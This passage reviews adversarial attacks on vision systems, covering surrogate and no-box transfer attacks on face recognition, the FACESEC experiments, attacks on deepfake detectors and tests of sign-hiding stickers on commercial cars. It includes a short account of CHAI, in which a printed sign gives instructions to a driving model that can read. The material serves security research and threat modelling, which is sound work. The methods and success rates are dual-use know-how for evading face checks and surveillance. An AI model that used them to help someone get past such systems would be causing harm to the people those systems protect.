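An attacker who cannot query the target model enough can build the attack on a surrogate. The surrogate may be a public model, a model the attacker has trained on similar data, or a model trained to imitate the target. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes an early version of imitation, in which the attacker knows neither the target's architecture nor its training data and uses the target's outputs to train a substitute.

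An attack can transfer from a surrogate to the target model because models trained for the same task tend to respond to similar features. According to Suya and colleagues, transfer depends on how similar the two models' decision boundaries are near the input and on whether the attack exploits something the models share. An attack that relies on peculiarities of the surrogate has overfitted to it and fails to transfer.

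Xiao, Gao and colleagues observed this overfitting in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, using patterns shaped like eyeglass frames. As they allowed larger changes to the pixels, success on unseen models rose until each value could change by about 40 on the 0 to 255 scale, then fell. Starting the pattern from an image of the victim's face instead of the attacker's raised the impersonation success rate on one unseen model, CosFace, from 36.75% to 49.75%.

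To fix this, they restricted the pattern to pictures that a face-generating model can produce, so that the frames resemble parts of a real face. They designed the patterns on a public model, ArcFace, and pasted them digitally onto 400 pairs of photographs for each goal. The table compares these patterns with ordinary optimised ones and with a simple control, in which they cut the same region out of the victim's photograph and pasted it onto the attacker's.

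| Target | Dodging, ordinary pattern | Dodging, face-like pattern | Impersonation, pasted cut-out | Impersonation, ordinary pattern | Impersonation, face-like pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace (the surrogate) | 100% | 99.75% | 47.25% | 100% | 100% |
| CosFace | 29.75% | 61% | 37% | 36.75% | 58.25% |
| FaceNet | 70.5% | 93.75% | 30% | 27.25% | 46.25% |
| Face++ (commercial) | 16.25% | 79.75% | 24.25% | 19% | 34.25% |
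| Aliyun (commercial) | 73.5% | 99% | 9% | 6.5% | 17% |

Near-perfect results on the surrogate are weak evidence of how an attack will perform on unseen models. On all four unseen models, the ordinary pattern was no better for impersonation than the cut-out, which needs no optimisation and no model. The face-like pattern beat both, but on FaceNet and the two commercial services, impersonation still succeeded much less often than dodging. A claim that an attack "transfers" is therefore incomplete unless it includes the attacker's goal, such as impersonation or dodging.

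Another control supports the explanation that faces share features across models. Patterns from a generator trained on cars fooled ArcFace 98.5% of the time but CosFace only 9.5%, so restricting the search was not enough by itself to fool both models reliably.

In the much smaller physical test, one volunteer wore printed frames designed for three victims. The researchers reported similarity scores, so the test does not give a success rate for a real door.

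### Combining several surrogates

An attacker can also discourage overfitting by designing one pattern against several models at once:

$$\max_{p}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(f_j(t(x_p)),y)\big]$$

Here $x_p$ is the scene with the pattern $p$ in it, and $f_1$ to $f_m$ are the surrogates. The rest of the expression averages over viewpoints and lighting, as physical attackers already do. A pattern that exploits a quirk of one surrogate gains little from the others, so the search favours weaknesses they share.

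Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Got My “Invisibility” Patch*, use a variant of this idea to hide faces from face detectors, which find a face before any recognition starts. They map which parts of the picture each of three public detectors relies on, average the maps, and design two cheek patches that spread the detectors' attention away from the face. Their attacker knows nothing about the target detector and does not query it while designing the patches, but has full access to the three public detectors and has eight photographs of the wearer.

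Ma and colleagues report that, at a distance of 60 cm, adding a second detector increased attack success by 40% and adding a third increased it by a further 12%. They measured these gains on detectors they were attacking and then chose to use three, so their choice used a little feedback that the threat model doesn't include.

The patches are 5 by 6 cm each, and smaller ones quickly lost their effect. In videos recorded 30, 60 and 90 cm from the camera, one detector missed the face in 99.5%, 98.3% and 94.6% of frames. Without patches, it found the face in every frame, and patches with random patterns did not hide the face either. The patches also fooled four phones, a laptop, a payment app and a surveillance camera, but the paper shows representative pictures of these tests instead of success rates. Hiding from a detector helps someone avoid surveillance but not pass a face check, since the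 payment app only reported that it found no face.

Kaznacheev and colleagues used a single surrogate, ArcFace. Their attacker submits pairs of images to it and sees the similarity scores, but never uses its weights. They designed a grey forehead patch by adding random blobs and keeping those that most reduced the score for two photographs of the same person. The text reports about 10,000 queries, while one of the graphs shows a budget of about 20,000. They then tested the same patch on FaceNet without querying it during the design.

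| Forehead covering, added digitally | ArcFace (queried) | FaceNet (unseen) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% |
| Optimised patch | 80.7% | 86.4% |

The 86.4% on FaceNet overstates how well the attack transfers, because another person's forehead already gave 68.2%. The optimisation added only 18 percentage points on FaceNet, compared with 75 on ArcFace.

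Ten people then wore the printed patch in one-minute videos, indoors and outdoors. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. The researchers did not report a physical test of a patch showing another person's forehead, so it is unclear how much of the FaceNet result came from the patch's design. The patch only achieves dodging, so it would not get anyone through a door controlled by face recognition.

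### No-box attacks with ten or twenty images

These surrogate attacks all assume that the attacker can get a capable model. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) removes that assumption too. Its attacker has no model trained on a large image collection and has at most 20 labelled images from two classes, or ten images of two people for face recognition.

A normal classifier trained on 20 images memorises them and learns little that transfers. Li and colleagues therefore gave their small model a different task. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then draws a new one from the compressed version. They chose one image from each class as a prototype and trained the network to draw the right prototype whenever it saw any image of that class:

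$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x_i))-x^{(y_i)}\big\|^2$$

$\mathrm{Enc}$ compresses the image $x_i$, $\mathrm{Dec}$ generates the new one, and $x^{(y_i)}$ is the prototype for the class of $x_i$. To reproduce the prototypes well, the network has to learn what distinguishes the classes. The attacker then alters an image so that the network no longer generates the right prototype, and submits the altered image to the target.

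| Surrogate | Average accuracy of eight target classifiers |
|---|---|
| Normal classifier, 20 images | 81.29% |
| Autoencoder with prototypes, 20 images | 31.26% |
| Public classifier, 1.2 million images | 36.26% |

Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The comparison with the public classifier somewhat favours the autoencoder, because the researchers gave their own attack an extra step that improves transfer and ran only the basic iterative method on the public model. It still shows that keeping the weights and training data secret and refusing queries did not protect these classifiers.

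The researchers also attacked Clarifai's commercial celebrity recogniser. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 15.40% when each pixel could change by up to 10% of its range, and to 33.67% when the limit was 8%. Using a public face model trained on millions of images as the surrogate was more effective, reducing accuracy to 14.29% and 21.85% respectively.

These attacks edited pixels across the whole image to make the model give any wrong answer. They satisfy strict limits on model knowledge and data access but violate a ban on digital input manipulation. To use them, an attacker at the door would have to turn the pattern into something that can be worn or held.

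Later papers define "no-box" differently. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the attacker must have only a few examples, because with enough of them the attacker could train a model much like the target, and the ban on using the target's training data would no longer be a real limit. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation* (2022), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argue that the earlier attack met the no-box condition only "in a loose sense", and present one that trains no model at all. A threat model that uses the term should therefore specify how many examples the attacker has and whether the attacker may train on them.

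### A surrogate and 100 scores

A few answers from the target can make a surrogate much more useful. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) create a synthetic face that the target matches with a chosen person, even though the two look different. Their attacker has a photograph of the person, a face model, and a second model that turns feature vectors back into pictures. The attacker can also upload pairs of images to the target and read the similarity scores.

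The attacker prepares 100 reference faces that share an attribute, such as being male, and asks the target how similar each is to the chosen person. These scores act as coordinates. If $s$ is the list of scores, the attacker calculates

$$w=R^{-1}s$$

where $R$ is a table of the reference faces' similarities to one another, according to the target. The weights $w$ specify how to mix the reference faces. The attacker mixes their feature vectors in the surrogate in these proportions and turns the result into a picture. This works if both models arrange faces in a similar way.

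The method is non-adaptive, meaning the attacker chooses all 100 comparisons in advance. Defences that look for a series of gradually changing queries would therefore have nothing to detect. The table shows how often synthetic male faces fooled Amazon's face-comparison service on one collection of photographs. An attempt counted as a success only if the service accepted the match and the synthetic face had the intended attribute.

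| Answers from the target | Default threshold (0.8) | Strict threshold (0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| None, transfer only | 0.01% | 0% |
| 100 scores for the chosen person | 69.33% | 0.41% |
| The same, plus scores between reference faces | 93.87% | 13.70% |

The abstract describes the attack as needing a single query of 100 face images, but the table $R$ requires up to $100^2 = 10{,}000$ further scores. The attacker can reuse these scores for every victim, so 100 is a fair figure for each additional victim but not for the first. Transfer alone did much better on another collection of photographs, reaching 47.96%.

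The attack needs digital uploads, so it does not work directly against a camera. Kim and colleagues instead used their synthetic faces as profile pictures on dating apps. A real person then passed the live face check, and the apps marked the profile as verified. The closest equivalent for door entry is an enrolment system that accepts uploaded photographs. The simplest defence is to return only "accept" or "reject", which would hide the scores the attack depends on.

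### Does the reuse of public models make full knowledge realistic?

Researchers often defend white-box threat models as a worst case, but *Invisible Mask* argues that full knowledge is also realistic. Application developers rarely train face models themselves, because they lack the labelled data and the expertise. Instead, they use a well-known model with its published weights or buy one from a specialised company, so an attacker can build an exact copy.

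The argument works for published weights, which anyone can download. It is weaker for purchased models, because the seller need not publish the weights. An attacker might extract them from a device, but Feng and colleagues cite an analysis of Tesla's automatic wipers in which specialists found it hard to fully reconstruct the model, even after considerable reverse engineering.

*Invisible Mask* did not test its claim about developers. Its experiments used a public version of FaceNet and assumed that the target used the same one. Even full knowledge of the model did not guarantee success. In calculations on a large photograph collection, the attackers found a workable arrangement of lights for 73% to 76% of the victims the model rated most similar to them, but for only 14% to 19% of the least similar group tested.

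The results of Xiao and colleagues partly test whether commercial services run public models. The ordinary pattern designed on ArcFace achieved impersonation 100% of the time on ArcFace itself, but only 19% on Face++ and 6.5% on Aliyun. If either service had simply used ArcFace, the pattern should have worked about as well there. Ordinary patterns designed on CosFace and FaceNet succeeded at most 20% of the time on either service, and even the best face-like pattern reached only 35%. These two large vendors apparently did not run exact copies of the three public models, though smaller developers may.

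About half of the practitioners in Grosse and colleagues' survey adapted third-party models, which supports a more modest version of the argument. Adapting a model usually changes its weights, so the original gives the attacker a good surrogate instead of an exact copy. Suya and colleagues add that suitable public models are common for images but may not exist in other fields, especially where security matters.

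Reuse can also give attackers query access without the weights. Hiding an app's scores does little to protect it if an attacker can buy scores from the same supplier. Kim and colleagues used scores from Amazon's service to design their faces, then got the faces verified on Bumble and Badoo, two dating apps publicly known to use that service. The attack also partly worked on Tinder, although nobody has confirmed which service Tinder uses.

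The door's owner can ask the vendor where the model came from. If the door uses published weights unchanged, the threat model should include a white-box attacker, even if the installation is secret. If the vendor has retrained a public model, the threat model should at least assume that the attacker can use the original as a surrogate. If the same model also answers queries online, an attacker can learn about it there, even if the door allows only three attempts.

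## Measuring what each restriction costs the attacker

Most papers on physical attacks fix one set of restrictions and report how often the attack works, so a reader can't tell which restriction limited the attacker. To separate their effects, an experiment has to lift the restrictions one at a time against the same system. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) does this for face recognition, varying how the attacker changes the picture, what the attacker knows, whether the goal is dodging or impersonation, and how many faces one pattern has to work on.

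### The FACESEC experiment

The experiment covers five public face models: VGGFace, FaceNet and three versions of ArcFace with different numbers of layers. In the main tests, each system had to identify 100 people who all appeared in its training set, a task Tong and colleagues call "closed-set" recognition. They added a final layer with one output per person to each public model, then trained the model further on 150 photographs of each person. They then attacked one new photograph of each person, so each percentage point below represents one photograph.

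The digital attack could change every pixel by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. The other three could each use any colour, but only in one area: eyeglass frames, stickers on the forehead and cheeks, or a face mask. The stickers covered about 20% of the picture. The mask carried a coarse grid of 16 by 8 coloured cells, because cloth cannot hold fine detail.

An attacker without full knowledge designed the pattern on a surrogate.

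| The attacker knows | Surrogate's architecture | Surrogate's training photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The other four architectures, combined | Other photographs of the same 100 people |
| The training set | The other four architectures, combined | The target's own |
| The architecture | The target's own | Other photographs of the same 100 people |
| Both | None needed, since the attacker uses the target itself | None needed |

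In the last row, "both" means white-box access, which is more than having the architecture and the training set. Tong and colleagues assume that an attacker with those two things can reproduce the system exactly, but two training runs on the same data usually end with different weights.

### How input limits and knowledge limits interact

These are the success rates for dodging on FaceNet.

| Change to the picture | Knows nothing | Knows the training set | Knows the architecture | Knows both |
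|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 83% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Eyeglass frames | 13% | 16% | 90% | 100% |
| Stickers | 1% | 1% | 92% | 100% |
| Face mask | 30% | 42% | 83% | 100% |

With full knowledge, the digital attacker and the sticker attacker both succeeded 100% of the time. Losing all knowledge reduced the digital attacker's success rate to 83% and the sticker attacker's to 1%. The effect of each restriction depends on the other, so adding their separate effects doesn't give their combined effect.

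The size of this interaction is

$$I=\big[s_{\text{digital, none}}-s_{\text{sticker, none}}\big]-\big[s_{\text{digital, both}}-s_{\text{sticker, both}}\big]$$

where $s$ is the success rate for a type of attack and a level of knowledge. It is zero when the two costs simply add up. For stickers on FaceNet it is $(83-1)-(100-100)=82$ points. The next table gives success with no knowledge on all five systems. With full knowledge, these three attacks succeeded at least 94% of the time on every system.

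| System | Digital | Stickers | Face mask | Interaction, stickers | Interaction, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 40% | 5% | 26% | 39 points | 20 points |
| FaceNet | 83% | 1% | 30% | 82 points | 53 points |
| ArcFace18 | 87% | 1% | 27% | 86 points | 60 points |
| ArcFace50 | 87% | 0% | 29% | 82 points | 58 points |
| ArcFace101 | 81% | 4% | 26% | 76 points | 58 points |

The interaction appears on every system, but it is smaller for masks and much smaller on VGGFace.

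The digital attacker in this comparison was also limited because every change had to be faint. An attacker who could set any pixel to any value could paste in the sticker, and so would never do worse than the sticker attacker. The table therefore compares faint changes across the whole image with strong changes in one area. On VGGFace with full knowledge, frames, stickers and masks all slightly outperformed the digital attack.

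The 1% for stickers also depends on the attack methods of the time. Tong and colleagues used two standard techniques for improving transfer, combining several surrogate models and adding momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next. For an attacker who knew only the training set, together they raised the success rate of digital attacks by as much as 55 points, but added at most 16 points for masks, 11 for frames and 4 for stickers. Tong and colleagues leave improving transfer for frames and stickers as an open problem. The face-like eyeglass patterns of Xiao and colleagues suggest that better methods can raise such low figures.

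In these tests, the researchers designed each pattern for one photograph and pasted it onto that same photograph without printing it. An attacker at a door doesn't know which frame the camera will capture. The 100% success rate for stickers shows that a small area was enough, but it doesn't measure how much success an attacker would lose by having to work through a camera.

An attack's success also depends on the type of object used. Tong and colleagues retrained the five systems on faces partly covered by adversarial rectangles, a published defence. Masks still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the systems. On the fifth, FaceNet, the defence cut the success of masks from 100% to 24% but was much less effective against frames and stickers. A claim of resistance to "physically realizable attacks" should therefore name the objects tested.

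### Impersonation, and one pattern for many faces

To test impersonation, Tong and colleagues made each person's target the next person on the list, so the attacker couldn't choose a lookalike. With no knowledge of the model, frames, stickers and masks succeeded at most 2% of the time on any closed-set system, while the digital attack succeeded 11% to 23% of the time. Knowing the architecture raised the success rates for the three objects to between 21% and 28% on FaceNet, but to no more than 5% on the other systems. With full knowledge, they rose to between 50% and 100%. Impersonating a particular person therefore depends on knowledge of the model even more than avoiding recognition does.

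An attacker may also want one design that works for several people, for instance to sell copies. To find one, Tong and colleagues solved

$$\max_{\delta}\;\min_{i=1,\dots,N}\;\ell\big(S(x_i+M\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_N$ are photographs of different people, $y_i$ is the correct name for photograph $x_i$, $S$ is the face system, $\ell$ is its error and $M$ marks the area of the pattern $\delta$. At each step, the search improves the pattern for the face on which it currently works least well. The table shows dodging with full knowledge.

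| System and attack | 1 face | 5 faces | 10 faces | 20 faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, digital | 100% | 100% | 80% | 21% |
| FaceNet, stickers | 100% | 100% | 98% | 61% |
| FaceNet, mask | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| ArcFace50, digital | 100% | 80% | 37% | 5% |
| ArcFace50, stickers | 91% | 28% | 6% | 0% |
| ArcFace50, mask | 99% | 98% | 81% | 72% |

The mask did far better than the digital attack when they had to work for 20 faces, so the restriction to an object no longer seems to be a disadvantage. A search for the best average result might do even better, because the search used here can concentrate on a single face for which no pattern would work. The attacker also had all the photographs in advance, so the figures don't show how well a pattern would work for a buyer the attacker has never seen.

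### Systems that recognise people they never trained on

A typical door reader recognises people who were not in the training set, which Tong and colleagues call "open-set" recognition. They attacked the public models directly, using two photographs of each of 100 people, one to attack and one as the stored record. When the attacker had no knowledge of the system, the dodging results differed from those in the closed-set tests.

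| Target | Digital | Eyeglass frames | Stickers | Face mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 26% | 79% | 56% | 67% |
| FaceNet | 55% | 54% | 13% | 62% |

On VGGFace, the digital attack was the weakest of the four. So on at least one open-set system, having to use an object does not make an attacker without knowledge much less effective.

Tong and colleagues conclude that open-set systems are more vulnerable when the attacker knows nothing. This holds here for the three object attacks, but the digital attack did worse than in the closed-set tests. The two sets of tests also seem to use different surrogates. All eight figures in the table match appendix results for a single surrogate (FaceNet against VGGFace and VGGFace against FaceNet), whereas the closed-set attacker combined four models. The weaker surrogate may explain the drop in digital success.

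Stickers and masks may succeed partly because they cover some of the face. Against VGGFace, stickers succeeded 48% to 56% of the time and masks 67% to 72%, whichever of five surrogates the attacker used. If the optimised pattern caused most of the success, the choice of surrogate should matter more. Testing plain stickers and plain masks would show how much of the success comes from covering the face, but FACESEC does not include such a test.

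Impersonation remained hard, with objects designed on one model making another accept the wrong person at most 12% of the time. Sharing one pattern among many faces was easier than in the closed-set tests. When the attacker had full knowledge, stickers designed for 20 faces worked 90% to 100% of the time on four of the five systems. For the fifth, ArcFace50, the published figure drops from 100% at ten faces to 0% at 20, which is probably a misprint.

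### Does the architecture matter more than the training data?

Tong and colleagues conclude that knowing the architecture helps an attacker much more than knowing the training data, and their closed-set dodging results seem to strongly support this. Averaged over five systems and four attacks, knowing the architecture raised attack success by 34 points compared with knowing nothing, while knowing the training set raised it by 3.5.

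The experiment may understate the value of the training data. An attacker without the training set still had other photographs of the same 100 people, and so knew who the system could identify. The 3.5 points measure the value of having the exact photographs instead of close substitutes. An attacker who doesn't know who is in the system, or who has no photographs of them, would probably lose more.

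Measuring the value of knowing the architecture raises a different problem. Each closed-set target started from a public model's weights, and the surrogates presumably did too, since the paper says the researchers initialised "each closed-set model" this way. If so, an attacker who supposedly knew only FaceNet's architecture also had the exact weights from which the target's training began.

The appendix allows a partial check. Tong and colleagues trained a second open-set FaceNet, called FaceNet+, on a different collection of photographs. It has the same architecture as the public FaceNet, and the paper doesn't mention any shared starting weights. The table shows how well dodging patterns made using different surrogates worked on the public FaceNet.

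| Surrogate | Digital | Eyeglass frames | Stickers | Face mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet+ (same architecture) | 94% | 61% | 15% | 63% |
| VGGFace | 55% | 54% | 13% | 62% |
| The three ArcFace versions | 22–25% | 34–37% | 10–12% | 48–53% |

Sharing an architecture helped the digital attack a lot, but it raised the stickers' success rate by only 2 points over VGGFace. In the opposite direction, from FaceNet to FaceNet+, stickers worked 1% of the time. The stickers' success rates in both directions are far below the 92% of the closed-set test, so shared starting weights probably explain much of that 92%. The check can't prove this, because the closed-set surrogate also learned the same task and the same 100 identities as its target.

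### Evidence about shared starting weights

Other experiments support this. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) reports that adversarial examples transfer better from a public model to a fine-tuned version of it than between two independently trained networks. *Renofeation* (2020) found that attacks built on the original model worked less well the further fine-tuning had moved the model's weights from their starting point.

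Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, trained 352 image classifiers from 21 public models, known as backbones. One of their attacks uses nothing but the backbone:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;1-\cos\big(f_B(x+\delta),\,f_B(x)\big)$$

The attack adds a faint perturbation $\delta$ to the picture $x$ so that the backbone's feature vector $f_B$ points in a different direction. The attacker doesn't need to know what the finished classifier does or what labels it uses. The attack came close to white-box success and did better than an attack that queried the target, though the querying attack had only ten queries per picture.

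The comparison by Arakelyan and colleagues suggests that once the attacker has the backbone's weights, knowing more about how the developer made the target adds little. They conclude that the weights help the attacker about as much as all the other details do, but the surrogates used to represent those details started from the same backbone. Attacks from surrogates worked almost as well as white-box attacks when the developer trained only the new final layers, but much less well when the developer retrained all the weights.

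A threat model that grants the attacker "the architecture" should therefore specify whether this includes the starting weights. A vendor of the camera-controlled door that fine-tuned a public FaceNet gives attackers much more information than one that trained the same architecture from scratch.

### Newer experiments that vary the factors separately

*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) tested attacks in which the attacker's and defender's models could differ in image source, architecture, and the balance between the two classes they had to tell apart. Attacks did much better when the architectures matched. But the models were fine-tuned from standard image classifiers, so those with the same architecture may again have had the same starting weights.

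Class imbalance affected how easily attacks succeeded, an effect that FACESEC could not show. When 80% of the training pictures belonged to one class, Alecci and colleagues could easily make the model mistake the rarer class for the common one, but the reverse was very difficult. An attacker can often guess which class is rarer without seeing the training data.

A mismatch in "data" can also refer to the pictures under attack rather than the training data. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) tested attacks on systems that label a face picture as real or manipulated. The strongest attack succeeded 89.8% of the time on a different model, and 66.7% when the pictures also came from another collection. The attacker's and defender's models had the same training data throughout, and only the pictures under attack changed, so the drop doesn't measure how much an attacker's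 success falls without the training set.

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) provide the cleanest separation so far of the effects of architecture, pretraining and training data. They trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. They then compared pairs of detectors that shared one factor with pairs that did not, keeping the other factors matched. One attack was AutoAttack, a standard set of strong digital attacks. The other averaged over small rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise, as physical attackers do on a larger scale.

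| Shared by surrogate and target | Gain in success, AutoAttack | Gain in success, averaged attack |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 22.3 points | 13.5 points |
| Pretraining | 9.4 points | 21.3 points |
| Training data | 3.2 points | 19.0 points |

In the AutoAttack column, as in FACESEC, knowing the architecture helped the attacker far more than knowing the training data. With the averaged attack, knowing the training data helped more. The ranking therefore depends on the attack, and the data may matter more to physical attackers than FACESEC suggests. However, both attacks were digital, and Mamede and colleagues trained each detector only once.

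Their figures also show that sharing an architecture raised success more when the pair also shared pretraining, and so started from the same weights. Under AutoAttack, pairs with different pretraining averaged only 2% or 3% success. One in six of those pairs shared an architecture, so even if all the successes came from them, their average could not exceed about 18%. Sharing an architecture added 22.3 points overall, so it must have added at least about 28 points when the pretraining matched too.

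The choice of surrogate can matter more than any of these factors. Averaged over all surrogates, AutoAttack succeeded 7.2% of the time and the averaged attack 19.5%. When Mamede and colleagues instead counted a picture as vulnerable if any altered version fooled the target, success rose to 64.5%. For this count, they used only surrogates that had a different architecture and lacked the target's full training set. The attacker had 60 to 80 altered versions of each picture. Someone who can upload pictures freely could try them all, but an attacker facing a door that locks after three attempts would lose most of that advantage.

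## Testing the threat model on a finished product

Most of the success rates reported so far measure model-level success, or fooling a model on single pictures or video frames. A threat model for a finished product also needs evidence of system-level success, or changing what the whole product does. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on cars already on the market. Earlier tests had each used a single vehicle model, which some did not identify. Wang, Xie and colleagues used four, and they estimate that their setup accounts for at least 33.2% of the commercial sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023.

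### Hiding signs from four cars

The attacker in these tests wants a car to miss a real sign. They can put printed patterns on or around the sign, but they cannot edit the camera's output and do not know which recognition model the car runs.

Wang, Xie and colleagues chose three published attacks: SIB, FTE and RP2, the method behind Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign stickers. They prepared each attack for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign, using the public object detectors YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates. They drove the cars towards the altered signs at 5 mph on sunny afternoons, three times for each combination of car, sign, attack and surrogate.

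The tests covered 30 of the 48 possible combinations because not every car recognizes both kinds of sign, and an attack that hides a sign can't be tested on a car that doesn't recognize that sign.

| Result over three runs | Combinations | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden every time | 2 | 6 of 6 |
| Never hidden | 28 | 0 of 84 |
| Total | 30 | 6 of 90, or 6.67% |

The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% for the same attacks, compared with 6.67% in the car tests. The 51.6% is the average rate at which attacks built on one research model transferred to another. Papers on sign attacks also usually count the pictures or frames that a model gets wrong, while the car tests count whole drives past a sign. Some of the drop comes from this change of unit, and some from the change of target from research models to cars.

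Three runs give little information about any one combination. An attack that works half the time would fail three times in a row one time in eight, and an attack that works 70% of the time would succeed three times in a row about one time in three. So "100%" for the two successful combinations means only that each succeeded in all three runs.

The 28 failures are much stronger evidence together than individually. If each of those attacks had worked 10% of the time, the chance of 84 straight failures would be about 1 in 7,000. The all-or-nothing pattern also suggests that the combination matters far more than chance variation between attempts, so the effective sample size is closer to 30 than to 90. The combinations are not a random sample of what attackers might try, but even if they were, two successes in 30 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 22%, a wide range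 that is still well below 51.6%.

The low average is most relevant to an attacker who has to pick a pattern without testing it. Someone who can rent the same model of car can try all six patterns (three attacks on two surrogates) in an afternoon and keep any that works. Anyone who cites the 6.67% in a threat model should therefore state whether the attacker can practise on an identical car.

### Three of the cars remembered signs

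The researchers found a feature in three of the four cars that the attack papers had not considered. Once the car detects a sign, it keeps the result in memory until the sign no longer matters, for instance because the car has passed it. The researchers call this spatial memorization because the memory ends at a place and not after a set time. The design is sensible because a speed limit still applies when, for example, a truck blocks the camera's view of the sign for a second.

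Memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to make a fake one appear. Because a single detection goes into memory, an attacker hiding a sign has to fool the system at every moment when it might detect the sign, while an attacker making a fake sign appear has to succeed only once.

Suppose the system has $n$ chances to detect a sign as the car approaches, and the attack succeeds at each one with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then

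$$P(\text{hidden}) = p^n \qquad\qquad P(\text{fake sign appears}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose an attack's success at each of ten moments is independent. An attack that hides a sign with 90% success at each moment keeps it hidden throughout $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ of the time. An attack that creates a fake sign with 10% success at each moment makes it appear at least once $1-0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$ of the time. An attack with a high success rate at each moment can therefore succeed less often overall than one with a low rate.

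| Success at each of ten moments | Real sign stays hidden | Fake sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost never | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | Almost always |
| 99% | 90% | Almost always |

Real moments are not independent, because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene. An attack that works on the first will probably work on the second. In the extreme case, where an attack either succeeds at all ten moments or fails at all ten, the 90% attack hides the sign 90% of the time and the 10% attack produces a fake sign 10% of the time. The rates for a real car should lie between these figures and the ones in the table.

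The average over frames can also conceal a distance at which the attack usually fails, and this worst distance matters more than the average when the goal is to keep a sign hidden. One sticker might work 99% of the time at nine moments but 20% of the time at the tenth, perhaps because the car is then very close, while another works 90% of the time at all ten. The first has a slightly higher average, 91%, but if the moments are independent, it hides the sign at all ten only about 18% of the time, against 35% for the second.

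Driving speed matters for the same reason. A car covers the last 30 metres before a sign in about 13 seconds at 5 mph and about 2 seconds at 30 mph. If the system checked for the sign ten times a second, it would have roughly 134 chances to detect it at 5 mph and 22 at 30 mph. An attack with a 99% chance of fooling each check, independently of the others, would hide the sign throughout the approach 26% of the time at 5 mph and 80% of the time at 30 mph. Motion blur and other effects would change these numbers, but tests at 5 mph may well make hiding a sign look harder than it would be in ordinary traffic.

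### Scoring attacks by what the car remembers

Wang, Xie and colleagues used this reasoning to define two measures of attack success, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks, which make a fake sign appear. Both estimate an attack's effect on the whole system, taking its memory into account, whereas the usual measures average over the model's outputs.

They rescored earlier attacks with the new measures and concluded that the usual model-level rate can misstate the system-level rate by around 50 percentage points. Some claims in the original papers no longer held under the new measures. They also showed that hiding a sign is never easier than making one appear when the system uses memory. In the simple model above, this follows because $p^n$ can't be larger than $p$, while $1-(1-p)^n$ can't be smaller than $p$.

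The success rates of the two kinds of attack can differ by 93.8 percentage points or more. With only five independent moments and a 50% chance of success at each, a real sign stays hidden 3.1% of the time and a fake one appears 96.9% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to face recognition cameras. If a door lock checks frames until one matches, an impersonator gets many attempts and needs only one to succeed. A person trying to dodge a surveillance system that raises an alarm on any match must go unrecognised in every frame. The way a product combines frames can therefore narrow or even reverse the usual gap in difficulty between impersonation and dodging.

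### An unknown model usually sits inside an unknown system

An attacker who doesn't know which model a car uses rarely knows about the parts of the system around it either, such as the memory. An attacker who learned only that a car ran YOLO v5 would not have needed to change any of the three attacks, but one who knew about the memory would have designed for the weakest distance or given up on hiding signs.

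Small design choices can reverse which attacks are likely to succeed. Suppose, as a variation on the earlier example, that a car stores a sign only after detecting it at two consecutive moments. Over ten independent moments, the attack that hides a sign 90% of the time at each moment succeeds about 92% of the time instead of 35%. The fake sign that works 10% of the time at each moment is stored about 8% of the time instead of 65%. An engineer might add this rule to prevent false alarms without noticing that it makes signs much easier to hide, and an outsider can't see the rule.

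A car that has the speed limit for a stretch of road stored in its map may also show the right number even if its camera misses the sign, so it would appear to resist the attack although its recognition model had failed. Wang, Xie and colleagues do not establish how much of the drop in success comes from memory, from maps or from patterns that did not transfer to the cars' models, so their 6.67% does not measure how robust those models are.

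Suppliers point to these surrounding parts when researchers publish a new attack. In February 2026, Ismail asked the industry about CHAI for *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*. CHAI is an attack that uses a printed sign to give instructions to a driving model that can read. A sign with the word "Proceed" could direct the model through a crosswalk with pedestrians on it. CHAI succeeded in 81.8% of the simulated driving tests and also worked on a miniature robotic car in a hallway, but nobody tried it on a production car.

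Mobileye, an Intel subsidiary that develops self-driving systems, replied that such an attack would matter only if one AI model did all the sensing and control. In its braking example, the car acts on what the majority of its three sensors (camera, radar and laser scanner) indicate. Its system also uses a map built from other cars' journeys, so it gives less weight to a sign that seems new and that other drivers have ignored.

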